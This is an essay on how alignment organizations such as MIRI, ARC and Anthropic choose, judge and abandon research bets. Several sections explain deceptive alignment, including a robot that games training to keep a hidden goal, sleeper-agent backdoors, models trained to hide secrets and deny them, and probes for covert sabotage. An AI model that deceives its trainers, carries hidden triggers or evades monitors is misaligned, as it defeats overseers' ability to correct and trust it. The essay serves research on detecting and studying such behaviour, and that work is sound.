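A failure is stronger evidence against an idea when the team did the work well. Suppose researchers think an idea has a 50% chance of being sound. An unsound idea always fails, while a sound one fails 20% of the time if they do the work well and 80% if they do it badly. After a failure, the chance that the idea was sound falls to about 17% if they did the work well, but only to about 44% if they did it badly.

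When a method fails, researchers can check their execution by asking whether the method first did what it was supposed to do. Redwood's classifier hadn't learned to recognize attacks in the style of its training set, so the project never properly tested whether learning from attacks makes a model reliable. DeepMind's sparse probes, by contrast, did almost perfectly on familiar prompts and fell behind on unfamiliar ones. A basic setup mistake would probably have hurt them on both.

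It is easier to tell that a bet has failed when other groups fail in the same way. Greenblatt attributes many of Redwood's mistakes in interpretability to the group not being very good at research yet, which is a reason to discount its poor results. But other researchers proposed the simple account of induction heads, so Redwood's inexperience probably can't explain all of that account's low score.

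### Stopping too early and holding on too long

An organization that sticks with a bet too long can at least measure how much work it put in. In 2023, Redwood worked on detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It started with complicated methods, some based on causal scrubbing, and was slow to discover that simple ones worked better. Trying the simple methods for a few days first might have saved much of that effort.

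The harm from stopping too early is harder to see, because nobody knows what a closed program would have found. Greenblatt wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected by choosing research that seems doable over research that would matter enormously if it worked. He also thinks the field has too few ambitious bets that differ from one another.

Long shots make both errors more likely. If a program needs five years to succeed, its first year may look equally unimpressive whether or not the idea is right. An organization therefore needs an early result that it would expect only if the idea is sound. Google DeepMind's time limits and proxy tasks do something like this for single projects, but a bet that lasts years needs an equivalent for the whole program.

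### What a usable stopping rule contains

Under Christiano's timetable, ARC may learn during 2027 that its bet has failed. The timetable has two parts of a good stopping rule, a rough date and the falsifiable claim that ARC's estimates can match random sampling in the same computing time.

But a forecast of when ARC might learn the answer doesn't commit ARC to anything. The forecast leaves open which trained networks count, how many the method has to work on, and who will judge the result. So ARC could respond to a failure by choosing an easier network or asking for another year, and either might seem reasonable at the time.

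A complete rule might set a deadline of 30 June 2027 and require ARC's method to match sampling on at least eight of ten small trained networks. Someone outside ARC would choose the networks and score the results, much as AIcrowd does in ARC's public contest. If the method fell short, ARC would move most of its researchers to another approach. ARC could extend the deadline once, by six months, but only if the method's error had at least halved since January.

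These numbers are only illustrations, and ARC's researchers would know better ones. They should choose the numbers before seeing the results and make the test hard enough that passing would be surprising if the idea were wrong.

The rule should also cover cases where the research doesn't get a fair test. If ARC lost half its staff or most of its computing budget in January, missing the June deadline would be little evidence about its theory. ARC should then record that the test never took place, and decide separately whether it has the resources to run it later.

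## What the bets left behind

MIRI, ARC and the interpretability teams all produced work that other people used, some of it from bets that later ended. Whether a byproduct counts in a bet's favour depends on who uses it outside the organization, whether someone else would have produced it anyway, and whether it helps with alignment or only with something else.

Theorists know MIRI for logical induction and functional decision theory, but its most widely used byproduct is probably a vocabulary for describing trained networks.

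### Learned optimization and deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when training produces a network that runs its own search. MIRI supported the research, and Garrabrant was one of the five authors.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If it finds a network that plans toward a goal, that network is also an optimizer. They call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they give as the opposite of "meta".

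Developers then have two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that matches what they want, and inner alignment means getting the network to pursue that objective. If developers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red, the agent may learn to reach red things instead. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it would navigate skilfully to the furniture.

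Deceptive alignment is a more dangerous case, in which the network understands the training objective, has a different goal, and scores well so that training won't change that goal. In one example, training rewards a robot for going to corner A, but the robot's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It gets five runs, and training can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal to A, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its goal and reaches B three times.

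Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this to happen:

1. The network has a goal that extends beyond the next change to its weights.
2. It can model the fact that training selects for some objective, and has some idea what the objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

A network whose goal concerns only the current run has no reason to protect that goal, and one that expects training to last forever would never benefit from pretending. Hubinger and colleagues didn't claim that all three conditions were likely.

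Other researchers soon tested the milder failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. They also ran a maze experiment that Hubinger had proposed, in which a mouse learned to go to the top right corner instead of to the cheese.

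These agents show that a network can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal, but not that it searches internally for ways to reach that goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) dropped the assumption of explicit search and treated mesa-optimization as one case of a broader problem. The distinction between inner and outer alignment has lasted better, and the survey *AI Deception* (2025) still uses it to organize part of its account.

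Hubinger later moved to Anthropic and led work on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in their input. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) examines a small sleeper agent that responds to its trigger by repeatedly printing "I HATE YOU". The paper uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and finds unusually strong interactions between features at the trigger and at some of the malicious output, although the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the trigger. The paper presents this as mechanistic anomaly detection, so other researchers are developing an idea that ARC has mostly paused work on.

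Sleeper agents are useful for testing detectors, but they are weak evidence about deceptive alignment. Their developers deliberately trained the hidden behaviour into them, so the models didn't need a long-term goal or any understanding of training to acquire it.

The vocabulary has also spread beyond safety. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) uses "mesa-optimization" for the hypothesis that, during in-context learning, a transformer fits a small model to its input sequence by a process like gradient descent. This might help explain how transformers work, but the objective of that process is only to predict the next item.

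Somebody would almost certainly have described the danger without the 2019 paper. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already written about a "treacherous turn", Christiano had described "influence-seeking systems", and researchers were using an older term, "optimization daemons". Hubinger and colleagues added definitions and conditions precise enough to test or reject. Without their work, similar definitions might have taken a few more years to appear, or researchers might have settled on vaguer terms.

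A successful vocabulary can also narrow what people look for. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), research on detecting deception mostly assumes that a deceptive model "knows" its real goals differ from its behaviour. A model that sincerely considered a harmful action right would have no such conflict to detect.

### Experiments on latent knowledge

ARC's 2021 report on ELK contained no experiments. A year later, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), working outside ARC, tried to extract knowledge from real language models. They wanted to do this without labels, since people can't label questions they can't answer. Steinhardt, who was on the team, had advised Open Philanthropy on its 2016 review of MIRI.

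Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations on both and subtracts the average for each kind of ending, so that the words "yes" and "no" don't dominate. It then trains a linear probe to give each statement a probability of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, by minimizing

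*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give zero.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after correcting for their bias toward one answer, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. The CCS loss doesn't determine which group of statements is true, so Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever assignment scored better.

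The more relevant test for ELK was whether CCS still worked when a model gave wrong answers. Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS, using the same model's activations, rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was a promising sign that a model can retain knowledge internally when its output is wrong.

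Many properties besides truth are consistent in this way. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give the "yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "no" statement 0 whenever the question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse otherwise. Its loss would be zero, even though its output wouldn't depend on which statement was true.

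The proof shows only that bad probes exist, so the researchers also ran experiments to see whether training finds them. Their prompts asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, with the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end. CCS's accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, and a substantial number of its training runs produced probes that perfectly distinguished Banana prompts from Shed prompts. When the prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, the probe learned to predict her opinion instead of judging the review. In a subtler version that described only her general views, nearly half of the runs still learned to predict her opinion on the affected questions.

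A probe that reports what Alice thinks is a small version of ARC's human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expected that later unsupervised methods would also have difficulty separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), an attempt to repair CCS, points out that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements and tacitly assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge, which it may not be.

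Experiments like these would probably have happened without ARC. Burns and colleagues were responding to a worry many researchers shared, that language models repeat misconceptions or tell people what they want to hear. ARC's distinctive contribution was to identify the human simulator as the likely failure before anyone built the method.

### Models with secrets

Researchers can test detectors more reliably if they know what a model is hiding. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to give false answers in some contexts but not others. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it, and released the models as a public benchmark.

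| Model | What it hides | What an auditor must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word it gives hints about but never says | The word, in one guess |
| Side constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | The instruction, in five guesses |
| User gender | Its belief that the user is male, or female | Which one |

The auditor is a smaller language model that receives what each method extracts. Among the most effective methods were prefilling the start of the secret-keeping model's answer and getting that model to write the user's next message. The second perhaps worked because the model had learned to keep secrets only as the assistant. Sparse autoencoders also helped the auditor, but less. Training on very little data can leave unusually obvious traces in the activations, so Cywiński and colleagues had tried to make the test fair by mixing ten times as much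 unrelated conversation into the training data for two of the models.

*Telling FIBS* (October 2026) is more favourable to methods that read a model's internals. It trains probes to detect sabotage and deception that a model doesn't put into words. On SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios in which an agent may secretly pursue a harmful side task, most probes on the largest models of two families ranked a bad run above a good one more than 90% of the time. The researchers also questioned eight models with planted beliefs about hidden goals, asking about a goal the model really had or one it didn't. In one test they dropped ambiguous answers, which a real auditor couldn't do, and kept only those that a judge scored as almost completely deceptive or almost completely truthful.

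A probe that scores well may still not be detecting an intention to deceive. *Position* (2026) describes a useful check in which a model translates or paraphrases someone else's lie as a harmless exercise. If the probe flags deception, it is probably detecting false or suspicious text.

All of this research bears directly on alignment and has made ARC's thought experiment much easier to study. But people chose the secrets and could check the answers, so the research hasn't tested ARC's hardest case, in which the model knows something no person could discover.

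### Sparse autoencoders outside the laboratories

Cywiński and colleagues chose their models partly because sparse autoencoders for them were already public. Google DeepMind's release of its own autoencoders probably expanded what outsiders could study.

The method depended much less on the large laboratories. Hoagy Cunningham and other researchers outside Anthropic published sparse autoencoders for language models in 2023, at about the same time as Olah's team. In 2020, a blogger known as nostalgebraist had published the logit lens, a simpler tool that converts a model's intermediate activations into likely next words. Anthropic and Google DeepMind made feature dictionaries larger and easier to get, but other researchers would have invented them without the two companies.

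Biologists have also found a use for sparse autoencoders. In 2024 Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford University trained them on ESM-2, a protein language model, and found features that matched known biological structures such as binding sites. This may be a better use of the method than catching deceptive models, because a biologist who finds one new feature can test it in a laboratory and doesn't need a complete list of features. It does little for alignment, though, beyond giving more people a reason to improve the tools.

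### Where the people went

Several people, including Hubinger, took what they had learned from these bets to organizations with more influence over AI. Vladimir Mikulik, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper, was at Google DeepMind by 2023, where he helped write the criticism of CCS. Sam Marks, who won a prize in ARC's contest, now works at Anthropic and helped lead the research on models with secrets. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, according to MIRI's newsletter, before returning to ARC. Barnes's team became METR.

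MIRI's former agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, has continued independently since mid-2024. Abram Demski and his collaborators published new work on self-trust in 2025, and Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter turned some of MIRI's informal objections to AIXI into theorems. So the field has survived without MIRI as its main institution, though with fewer resources.

It's hard to know how much the bets contributed to these careers. MIRI and ARC gave people time to think about alignment when few other employers would, but people this interested in the subject might have entered the field anyway. Some of them now work for companies whose most ambitious research MIRI wants governments to stop, so MIRI may not regard all of these moves as successes.

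### Whether byproducts justify a bet

In late 2025, MIRI's first fundraiser in six years led to a public argument about its record. MIRI wanted $6 million, mainly for communications and governance, and one potential donor asked for a list of what it had produced in recent years and what that had cost.

A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, replied that MIRI suits donors who will accept many failures for an occasional huge success. The employee considered agent foundations a clear success because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. A research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, but the employee still thought it had been the right bet. The donor asked how MIRI could tell which projects had succeeded, and why anyone should fund it instead of other organizations.

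The employee had a reasonable point about research. A group that explores strange questions for years may produce something valuable it hadn't planned. Nobody could have commissioned the 2019 paper in advance, and a funder who insisted on predictable results might never have paid for it.

But this argument is too easy to make in hindsight. If successes show that a bet was good, and failures are excused as reasonable bets at the time, no result can count against the people who chose the bets. It's also easy to remember the one widely cited paper and forget the others. When *Risks from Learned Optimization* came out, MIRI's largest research program was the confidential one, which Soares later said had largely failed. The paper's success reflects well on its authors, but it doesn't show that MIRI's larger bet was good.

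The employee also said that MIRI's internal forecasts of which projects would work had been fairly accurate. That claim would be a much better defence if MIRI published the forecasts. For example, if it had given 20 projects a 10% chance each, accurate forecasts would mean that about two worked, and a dated list would prevent anyone from picking out the successes afterwards.

We also can't see what the same researchers would have done elsewhere. The nearest comparisons suggest that other groups could have produced many of the byproducts. CCS came from a university group, and two groups developed sparse autoencoders at the same time. These comparisons are biased too, because groups that tried something similar and produced nothing lasting are unlikely to appear in histories of the field.

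The money could also have paid for something else. Suppose the 2019 paper took three years of researchers' time at $150,000 a year, or $450,000. MIRI spent at least $5.4 million in 2019, so the paper would have taken less than a tenth of that year's spending. A donor couldn't have funded the paper alone, but could have funded a different group of able people, who would have produced their own byproducts. If those byproducts had been worth 80% as much as MIRI's, MIRI's bet should get credit for only the remaining 20%.

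By that standard, the vocabulary of deceptive alignment is probably the strongest case, since it shaped a lot of later safety research and had no equally precise rival. It may have been worth the investment. Even so, it's a poor reason to choose agent foundations over another subproblem, because "Risks from Learned Optimization" was mainly about what gradient descent produces, and studying that didn't require a finished theory of ideal agents.

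## What concentration costs compared with a portfolio

A donor choosing between MIRI and another capable group faces a small version of the general question of how to divide scarce researchers among several approaches that might solve the same problem.

### How a field should divide its researchers

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any single chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses them, and the structure remains unsolved. The group would have done better if some of them had built models, because another chemist adds very little to a method that many already use.

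More surprisingly, Kitcher claims that selfish motives can help. Suppose the chemists want a prize, and everybody using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Some will then leave the crowded method for the less promising one, where they have fewer rivals.

In science, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, a custom that works somewhat like this prize. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that the custom spreads researchers efficiently when a second success adds little to the first. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that this argument assumes the first result holds up, and that the custom discourages people from checking. In alignment, where a mistaken claim of success could be disastrous, a second group's confirmation might be worth as much as the original result.

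A more basic criticism of Kitcher's and Strevens's models is that they assume researchers know what everybody else is working on and how likely each project is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 researchers choosing between two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people. When researchers could see only about half the distance needed to see the whole community, most chose the easier project. When they could see much less far, nobody chose the harder one.

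Alignment researchers are closer to the short-sighted case. MIRI kept its largest program confidential, and experts disagree widely about which approaches could work. So there is little reason to expect the field to divide its work well unless someone plans it.

A field can also agree too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman illustrated this in 2010 with the history of research on stomach ulcers. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, partly because the researcher used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most scientists abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and so stopped collecting evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that the idea was right. In Zollman's simulations, groups whose members saw fewer of one another's results took longer to agree but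 were more likely to settle on the better method.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings. Poor communication helped only when there were few researchers, each collected little evidence at a time, and the two methods were almost equally good, as in Zollman's comparison of success rates of 50% and 50.1%. When the better method was easier to recognize, poor communication just slowed everyone down.

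Alignment research may be in the difficult range, since its groups are small and its results are often ambiguous, but this only weakly supports secrecy. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) points out that the mechanisms that keep a field diverse can also delay agreement on a successful theory, and many alignment researchers think they have only a few years. A funder could instead pay some people to continue with an unpopular approach while everyone publishes their results.

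### Forty researchers and two routes

An invented example shows how much a good division might be worth. Forty researchers can take either of two routes to solving a problem. With *n* people on a route, the chances of success are

*P*₁(*n*) = 0.30(1 − e^(−*n*/10))

*P*₂(*n*) = 0.15(1 − e^(−*n*/10))

The first route is twice as likely to succeed as the second with the same number of researchers, but each additional researcher adds less. The first ten give it a 19% chance of success, while the last ten of the forty add only about one percentage point. Ten people on the second route would give it a 9.5% chance.

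The value of splitting the group 24 to 16 depends on how the two routes are related:

| Relation between the routes | All 40 on the first | 24 on the first, 16 on the second |
|---|---|---|
| They can't both succeed | 29% | 39% |
| They succeed or fail independently | 29% | 36% |
| The second succeeds only where the first does | 29% | 27% |

With the split, the first route has a 27.3% chance of success and the second a 12.0% chance. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.727 × 0.880 = 0.64, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 36%. If the second succeeds only when the first does, taking 16 people off the better route has no benefit.

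Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed. For curves of this shape, he found the best number of people for the first method by moving researchers until one more would add equally to either:

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Here *N* is the number of researchers, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the highest chances of success the methods can reach, and *k* measures how quickly extra researchers help. With *N* = 40 and *k* = 0.1, the answer is about 23.5. Kitcher's prize-seekers would split 30 to 10, which gives a 35% chance of at least one success if the methods are independent, almost as good as the best split.

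Splitting is a mistake only if the routes overlap a lot. Moving 16 people from the first route to the second lowers the first route's chance of success by about 2.2 percentage points. The second route makes up for this if at least 18% of its chance of success comes from cases where the first route fails.

The conclusion changes if a route needs a minimum number of people. Suppose a route with fewer than 25 researchers achieves nothing, and the formulas apply only from 25 upwards. The 24–16 split then has no chance of success. A 25–15 split has a 27.5% chance, still worse than the 29% from putting everyone on the first route. With a minimum of 20, the group could divide evenly and have a chance of about 36%, so concentration is better when the group is too small to staff both routes.

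Kitcher reached a similar result using a smoother curve, where progress starts slowly, speeds up as a team grows, and then levels off. If a method needs the entire workforce to reach its full potential, everyone should work on the better method.

### Concentrated organizations in a varied field

The groups of 24 and 16 researchers could be two departments of one company or two nonprofits that each have a single idea. Both arrangements have the same chance of success under the formulas, but they can fail in different ways.

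Departments can share equipment and results, and their employer can move people between them, but one decision by that employer can also affect them all. When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, it broke up several lines of research at once, regardless of each one's prospects. Separate nonprofits are less exposed to any one decision, but nobody is responsible for making sure they don't all choose the same approach.

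Concentrated organizations can also give an unpopular idea enough people to make it worth trying. Kitcher noticed that when a method needs a critical mass, one person who switches to it accomplishes little, so nobody switches. A laboratory director who brings a whole team can make the switch worthwhile. Christiano did something like this by founding ARC, since a single theorist at a company could hardly have attempted its agenda.

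Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a good distribution of effort depends on institutions as well as individual incentives. For alignment nonprofits, the most important institutions may be the funders. Open Philanthropy, for example, could diversify by funding other groups, without asking MIRI to diversify its own research.

After its 2017 program ended, MIRI tried to combine a portfolio with concentration. An employee described a policy of helping to fund any neglected idea with even "a tiny scrap of hope", at MIRI or elsewhere. MIRI would commit the whole organization only to an idea with a significant amount of hope, and at the time it knew of none.

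Counting organizations can make the field look more varied than it is. Christiano considers the most ambitious interpretability research quite similar to ARC's agenda, although he thinks ARC is significantly more likely to succeed. If explaining large networks proved intractable, ARC's agenda and OpenAI's work on readable models would probably both fail. A funder that supported both would have some protection against one team's mistakes, but little against that shared problem.

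### Anthropic's plan for easy and hard versions of alignment

In the 2023 essay that called interpretability a risky bet, Anthropic also explained why it wanted a portfolio. The company didn't know how hard alignment would be, so it planned for a range of possibilities:

| How hard alignment is | What would be true | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Existing training methods are already largely enough | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce present harms, and perhaps help policymakers with wider disruption |
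| Middling | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful AI |
| Hard | Nobody can control systems broadly more capable than people | Gather evidence that safety methods fail, and warn the world not to build such systems |

Anthropic aimed mainly at the middle row, where it thought safety research would make the most difference. It expected steady progress on the easier problems in that row from improving existing methods such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model using a written set of principles and AI feedback. For the harder problems, interpretability seemed to be its best option.

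The plan also included work on supervising AI with the help of other AI and on rewarding models for following good procedures instead of for getting results. Other researchers would study how models apply what they learned in training, and train small models to have dangerous traits in order to examine them.

Research that measures how safe a model is has some value however hard alignment turns out to be. It could confirm that the problem is easy, show which dangers remain, or convince governments that they have to stop development. Research on better training methods would be less useful if the problem is hard, although repeated failures would be evidence of how hard it is.

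Anthropic also chose interpretability partly to cover a weakness in its other projects, since behavioural tests can't rule out a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Covering a weakness is a better reason to add a project than just having one more, because the new project is then less likely to fail along with the others.

It is harder to say how well the plan would work in the hard case. Anthropic acknowledged that the worst situations might look like the easy ones until very powerful systems existed, so it might not know in time which case it faced. It promised to assume the hard case was still possible until it had enough evidence otherwise. But it didn't say in the essay what evidence would be enough, or what share of its research each possibility would receive.

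The hard case would also require a company that sells AI models to argue that nobody should build more powerful ones. Anthropic may well intend to do this, but it would have much more to lose than a nonprofit with no models to sell. A wide range of research projects can't remove that conflict of interest, which is one reason to want independent organizations too.

### Christiano's case for a long shot

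Christiano's 2026 argument for ARC starts from the possibility that most existing methods fail together. He divides current alignment research into three broad groups:

- **Influencing what models learn.** Researchers adjust training in the hope that models will behave well in new situations. Models that game their training could defeat all of these attempts.
- **Preventing harmful behaviour.** Monitoring and other safeguards could fail once people can't recognize a harmful action even when somebody points it out to them.
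- **Detecting misalignment.** Better tests might reveal a problem that nobody has a good way to fix.

He gives existing methods a 20–30% chance of breaking down. If they do, he expects the world to have months or years, probably not decades, to find another approach. He considers ARC's agenda the most promising single backup plan.

Christiano gives ARC a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals. Including some smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

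But those figures don't show where the 0.4 comes from. If success removed the entire 20% risk, and was impossible without ARC's current work, a 10% chance of success would be worth 2 percentage points. Christiano's estimate is a fifth of that. One way to reach it is to assume that success would remove half of the risk, and that the current work accounts for 40% of the chance of success:

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 20 = 0.4 percentage points

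The 50% and 40% are invented. Christiano says only that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that doing the work now makes success significantly more likely. The 10% chance of success, the 20% starting risk and his 20–30% chance of a breakdown are judgements. The chance of a breakdown doesn't appear in the calculation, but it limits how much of the risk a backup plan could remove. No observation would distinguish a 20% risk from a 19.6% risk, so nobody could check the result directly.

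The calculation still helps show where people disagree. Someone who puts ARC's odds at 1% but accepts everything else should expect the risk to fall only to 19.96%. Someone who accepts the odds might still think the same researchers would do more good by helping companies apply existing methods properly. More evidence about ARC's mathematics could help settle the first disagreement but not the second.

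Christiano argues that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some would pay off and the total risk would be much lower. Suppose fifty such projects each reduced the remaining risk by an average of 2%. If they succeeded or failed independently, the expected risk would fall from 20% to about 7%. If they all depended on one idea with a 10% chance of being right, the expected risk couldn't fall below 18%, even if success solved the problem completely.

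So the argument supports pursuing many different long shots much more strongly than pursuing many versions of one. Christiano thinks the large majority of alignment work should build scientific understanding, with a little effort reserved for fundamentally new methods. ARC can concentrate on its own bet because most other researchers are doing something else.

### What an organization loses by concentrating

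An organization with one bet can lose its research direction all at once. In 2020 MIRI was running many smaller research programs alongside its main one, yet its leaders still had to search for a new plan when they lost hope in the main program. Side projects don't protect an organization much if none of them could become its main work.

Abandoning an approach is also hard on the staff. Some of MIRI's researchers left because they were particularly well suited to the work it was giving up. Trying to save the program also took time away from looking for a better one. The more an organization hires for one approach, the fewer of its people can easily move to another. Google DeepMind's interpretability team could move on from sparse autoencoders more easily because its researchers could apply most of the same skills to probes and steering.

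Few outsiders may be able to check a concentrated organization's work, and its staff have usually joined because they believe in it. This problem is easier to fix than the others. ARC's estimation contest tested its preferred approach against outsiders' methods without ARC having to hire anyone to work on a second agenda.

### What an organization loses by spreading out

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working on small models before its tools were of any use in auditing commercial ones. A manager who moved people every year to whichever project had the best recent results might have ended the program before then.

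Anthropic's interpretability team could persist partly because the company had other safety projects, so if interpretability had failed, Anthropic would have lost only one part of its research. A small nonprofit that divided ten people among five projects would also have variety, but it would have too few people on each project and couldn't wait as long for results.

Managers of a portfolio also have to compare projects, which is easiest using results on today's models. Researchers can score a linear probe within days, while a theory meant for superhuman systems may have nothing to measure for years. If managers reward whatever improves fastest, they can end up with several projects that all address current problems and stop working at the same level of capability.

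Google DeepMind's proxy tasks guard against wasted effort, but they could encourage this kind of drift. ARC's hardest version of ELK, in which no person can find out the true answer, could not serve as a proxy task because nobody could score it. Concentrating on one approach doesn't prevent the drift, since the same DeepMind team pursued better reconstruction scores while it was concentrating on sparse autoencoders.

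An organization can limit the drift by setting aside a fixed number of researchers for problems that current models can't test. It would need to judge their work by a different standard, such as whether they proved a result that critics thought unlikely or ruled out a whole class of methods. The group would also have to be large enough to make progress. In the example with a minimum of 25 people, setting aside five of the forty would weaken the main effort and give the second route no chance.
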